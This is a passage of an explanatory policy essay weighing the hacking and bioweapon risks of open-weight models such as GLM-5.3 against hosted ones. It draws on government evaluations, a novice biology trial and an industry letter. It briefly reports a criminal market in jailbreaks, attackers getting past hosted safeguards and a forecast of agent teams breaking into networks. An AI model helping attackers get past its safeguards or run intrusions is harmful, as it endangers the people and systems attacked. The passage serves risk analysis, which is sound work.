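AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it had fewer networks than tasks. The networks also lacked active defenders, so an attack that works there might fail against a well-run company. But the testers made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so they probably underestimated them slightly.

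CAISI, which tests AI models for the American government, reached similar figures. It judged GLM-5.2 to be about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, from February 2026, and about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, from December 2025. That puts GLM-5.2 about four months behind in hacking and six months behind overall. CAISI assessed GLM-5.3 in September. The Straits Times reports that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, of which CAISI is part, called the model the most capable open-weight model yet for cyber tasks and estimated that it trailed the leading American systems by about four months.

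The difference was easy to see a year earlier. In CAISI's 2025 tests, DeepSeek V3.1 scored 40 percent on a set of hacking challenges, while GPT-5 scored 74 percent, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study*.

A lag in months doesn't show how much weaker an open model is. A model four months behind may be much weaker if closed models have suddenly improved, or nearly as good if they have not. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought a sudden improvement in April 2026, and AISI said its July estimate could not predict whether open models would follow. Anthropic's tests in September suggest that GLM-5.3 had nearly matched Mythos Preview at building exploits. Z.ai's own figures show a larger gap with the later Mythos 5, which scored 78.0 percent on ExploitBench to GLM-5.3's 54.4, although the two were almost level at finding known flaws.

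The lag between hosted and open models gives defenders time to prepare, and losing a few months of it could matter a good deal. As an invented example, suppose a new hosted model can find flaws that older tools miss. Software maintainers with access need two months to find and repair them, and users take another three to install the repairs. With a lag of seven months, the repairs are installed two months before an open model can find the same flaws. With a lag of four months, attackers have a month in which some machines are still exposed.

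The time is useful only if defenders can use the best models and attackers mostly can't. Many small organisations have no access to models like Mythos and depend on others to find the flaws in their software. A few months may also be less useful in biology, where preparing for a new threat can take much longer than installing an update.

### What a hosted model would deny

Attackers misuse hosted models too, as the GTG-1002 campaign showed. A developer deciding whether to host or publish a model should therefore compare those two options, rather than comparing publication with the model not existing.

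In the earlier example, the developer could host the model, and perhaps 30 percent of the 200 attackers would get past the safeguards. Those 60 people would succeed 3 percent of the time and the other 140 would succeed 2 percent of the time:

60 × 0.03 + 140 × 0.02 = 4.6

Publishing the model gives 6 successes. Hosting it would already have added 0.6, and publication adds a further 1.4. If every attacker could get past the hosted model's safeguards, publishing would add nothing beyond hosting. So the worse a critic thinks hosted safeguards are, the less reason they have to object to open weights, and a company that praises its own safeguards strengthens the case against open release.

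The criminal market is some evidence that hosted safeguards hinder attackers. Criminals sell each other jailbreaks, stolen access keys and models built for crime, and they would have little reason to buy these if ordinary accounts gave them what they wanted. Roye Bass, who studies ransomware at the security company Halcyon, told Axios that attackers can now build their own versions of these tools with GLM-5.2. But attackers can also pay to get past hosted safeguards, or at least sellers claim they can.

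Open models can also help attackers by being cheap, even when they add no new skill. AISI estimated that one long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek was also less capable, so it wasn't necessarily better value. But price may matter more than quality to attackers who try thousands of targets and need only a few attacks to succeed.

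### From ability to harm

A person can have a very knowledgeable model and still fail at the practical work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public experiment on this question. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that together model how to make a virus from its genetic sequence. The team randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without safety classifiers, so participants using them faced fewer safeguards than the providers' ordinary customers.

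The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 with models did (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without (6.6 percent). The difference is well within what chance would produce (P = 0.759).

The trial could have missed a real benefit from the models. The team had expected success rates of about 40 percent with models and 19 percent without, but the tasks turned out to be much harder. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

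Other results suggest a modest benefit. Of the people with models, 68.8 percent succeeded at growing cells, one of the core tasks, compared with 55.3 percent of the others (P = 0.059). The model users were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked. In an analysis added later, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95 percent credible interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models may have hindered people slightly or more than doubled their chances.

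The models often gave wrong technical details, and beginners may not have known enough to notice. People who used the models more didn't do better at growing cells. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, probably because physical skills are easier to learn by watching someone do them.

Several features of the trial make it a poor guide to a real attack. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did the tasks separately, which was easier than doing a complete project. But they worked only during fixed sessions, had just four hours of training in using models, and used models that are now more than a year old. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the results as a worst case. The trial also provides little evidence about experts, who can check a model's suggestions and ask better questions. Its funders, which included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body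 for leading AI companies, advised on the design but had no authority over it.

In hacking, there are fewer steps between getting a model's help and doing harm, because an attacker can run the code immediately and ask for corrections when it fails. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that no single task is holding back most of the criminal economy, but that private AI agents could transform it by helping with many tasks at once. One person could supervise a team of agents as they broke into networks. This is a forecast, and Saxe's examples of such attacks come from Anthropic's reports on Claude, a hosted model.

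There is less evidence that attackers use open models, and some of it is the forum talk about jailbreaking GLM-5.2. Jason Baker, who described that talk, also told Axios in June 2026 that much of the AI-generated malware researchers had found in real use wasn't very good, and that most criminals lacked the skill to use AI at scale. That was before GLM-5.3 came out, and more capable models may require less skill. It is also hard to know how much misuse goes undetected when no provider keeps a record.

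### What defenders gain

Z.ai argues that wide access helps the people who most need protection. According to Baptista and Chen of Reuters, it thinks advanced defensive tools should be available to open-source developers and small security teams rather than controlled by a few closed-model providers. It announced an "Open Source Shield" programme alongside GLM-5.3 to check selected open-source projects and give people access to the model for defensive work. Hugging Face benefited from this kind of access when it used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in it had suffered.

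Z.ai also benefits when people accept this argument. It is listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange, and its shares rose more than 2,000 percent between January and late June as GLM-5.2 attracted attention, according to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*.

Trusted access to a hosted model could give defenders much of the same help without giving it to everyone. But the provider has to decide whom to admit, and small teams in countries it doesn't serve may never qualify. Attackers can use a newly found flaw immediately, while defenders have to repair it and wait for users to install the update.

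In the first version of the invented example, the release raised the number of successful attacks from 4 to 6. Defenders using the model would have to stop a third of those 6 attacks to bring the number back to 4. If another model had already raised the number to 5.6, they would have to stop only about one in 15 to offset the new release. But if that other model was open, defenders could already use it too, so the new release would add less to their abilities as well as to the attackers'.

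Many of the benefits of open release, such as privacy and freedom to study the model, are unrelated to stopping attacks. Someone could accept that a release would cause more attacks and still favour it. That is a judgement about how much harm the benefits justify, and measuring attacks more accurately wouldn't settle it.

### A decision nobody can reverse

People who agree that a developer can't recall published weights still disagree about what follows from that. One commentator in Lawfare expects everyone to have a model as capable as Mythos 5 running on a desktop computer. He or she calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and wants governments to spend less effort on guardrails and export bans and more on securing their own and companies' systems.

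If somebody else will publish an equally good model, withholding one only delays the problem, though the delay helps if defenders use the time. The claim is also weaker while few companies can build such a model. Waiting is most useful when a developer expects to learn something soon that could affect the decision.

The danger from a released model can fade even though the release can't be undone. Copies of GLM-5.3 will still exist in five years, but by then stronger models may have found many of the software flaws it can find, and most users may have installed the fixes. Biological knowledge doesn't go out of date in this way. The permanence of a release is therefore a stronger reason for caution when a model can help someone make a pathogen than when it is good at finding software flaws.

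### The companies' letter and Anthropic's reply

On July 24, 2026, a group of companies argued for open weights in a public letter. *Major tech firms urge US to embrace open weight models* (Ergocun, 2026) counted 25 signatories at the start. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which reproduces the letter, lists more than 270 as of August 3, including Nvidia, Meta, Amazon, Google and OpenAI, but not Anthropic.

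The signatories argue that America will lead in AI by spreading it throughout the economy. Open weights let a small business or public institution build on an advanced model without training its own, and let customers keep control of their data and change suppliers. The signatories acknowledge "real and distinct risks", including that altered copies are hard to trace, but they reject a ban because defenders need models as good as the attackers'. They also point out that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't see, and that relying on a few providers creates single points of failure.

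Open weights are only partly like open-source software, which people can inspect and improve. Researchers can test an open model and study its internal processing, but they can't read its weights as they would read a program. Users of any software may ignore an update, but a malicious user of an open model has a strong reason to keep the unrepaired version.

The signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", which is their clearest disagreement with people who favour caution. If a government waits until a model has caused harm, the weights will already be on thousands of computers. But acting on fear alone could block useful models indefinitely, because nobody can prove that a model will never contribute to an attack.

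Many of the letter's signatories would profit from a policy that favours open models. AsiaOne's *Nvidia, Microsoft and other tech giants back open-source AI models* (2026) notes that Nvidia has its own open models, and that the heads of Microsoft and Palantir have promoted open models as a way for customers to control costs. At the time, American legislators were proposing a "kill switch" for AI models, and the administration was considering sanctions on Chinese developers. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) reads the letter as an attempt to discourage the government from banning or limiting open weights on safety grounds.

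OpenAI's position is harder to classify. It has published open weights and signed the letter, but it sells closed models and makes organisations register to use those best at hacking. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that on August 17, three days after Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned about open-weight models with cyber skills at or near the state of the art. His warning may not contradict the letter, since a company can oppose a ban on open weights and still think a particular model is too dangerous to publish.

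Anthropic's public reply addressed GLM-5.3, not the letter. Kumari reports that Anthropic is concerned about who can obtain and alter such a model, as well as what the model can do. Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 mainly with its own Mythos Preview, which shows how quickly an ability it had restricted became available to everyone. Marginal risk is better judged by comparing GLM-5.3 with the open models attackers already had. Those models scored zero on Anthropic's exploit test, which suggests that GLM-5.3 gave attackers new capability, at least for difficult exploits. The tests don't show how many attackers will use it or how much harm they will do. Anthropic also has a commercial reason to emphasise the danger, because it sells only closed models.

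### The Belfer Center's nine predictions

Both sides can fit the current evidence to their views. Supporters of open release can point to the small number of known attacks, and critics can answer that nobody can count all the attacks. If each side made predictions in advance, the results would be harder to explain away.

*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Belfer Center, October 15, 2026) examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a major terrorist attack that uses AI. It ends with two hypothetical scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions about how the first such cyber, biological or chemical attack may occur. Its first author, Stephen Casper, also co-wrote the review of open-weight risk management.

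A prediction is falsifiable if some possible event would prove it wrong. For example, someone might predict that attackers will use an altered open-weight model. If investigators found that the attackers had used an ordinary account on a hosted service instead, the prediction would be wrong, and the person who made it would have reason to worry more about hosted models.

Predictions about how an attack will happen can't be tested until an attack occurs, and a long period without one wouldn't disprove them. Investigators might also be unable to tell which model was used, especially if it ran on a private machine that the attackers had since destroyed. Even a clear result would come from a single attack, and the next one might be quite different.
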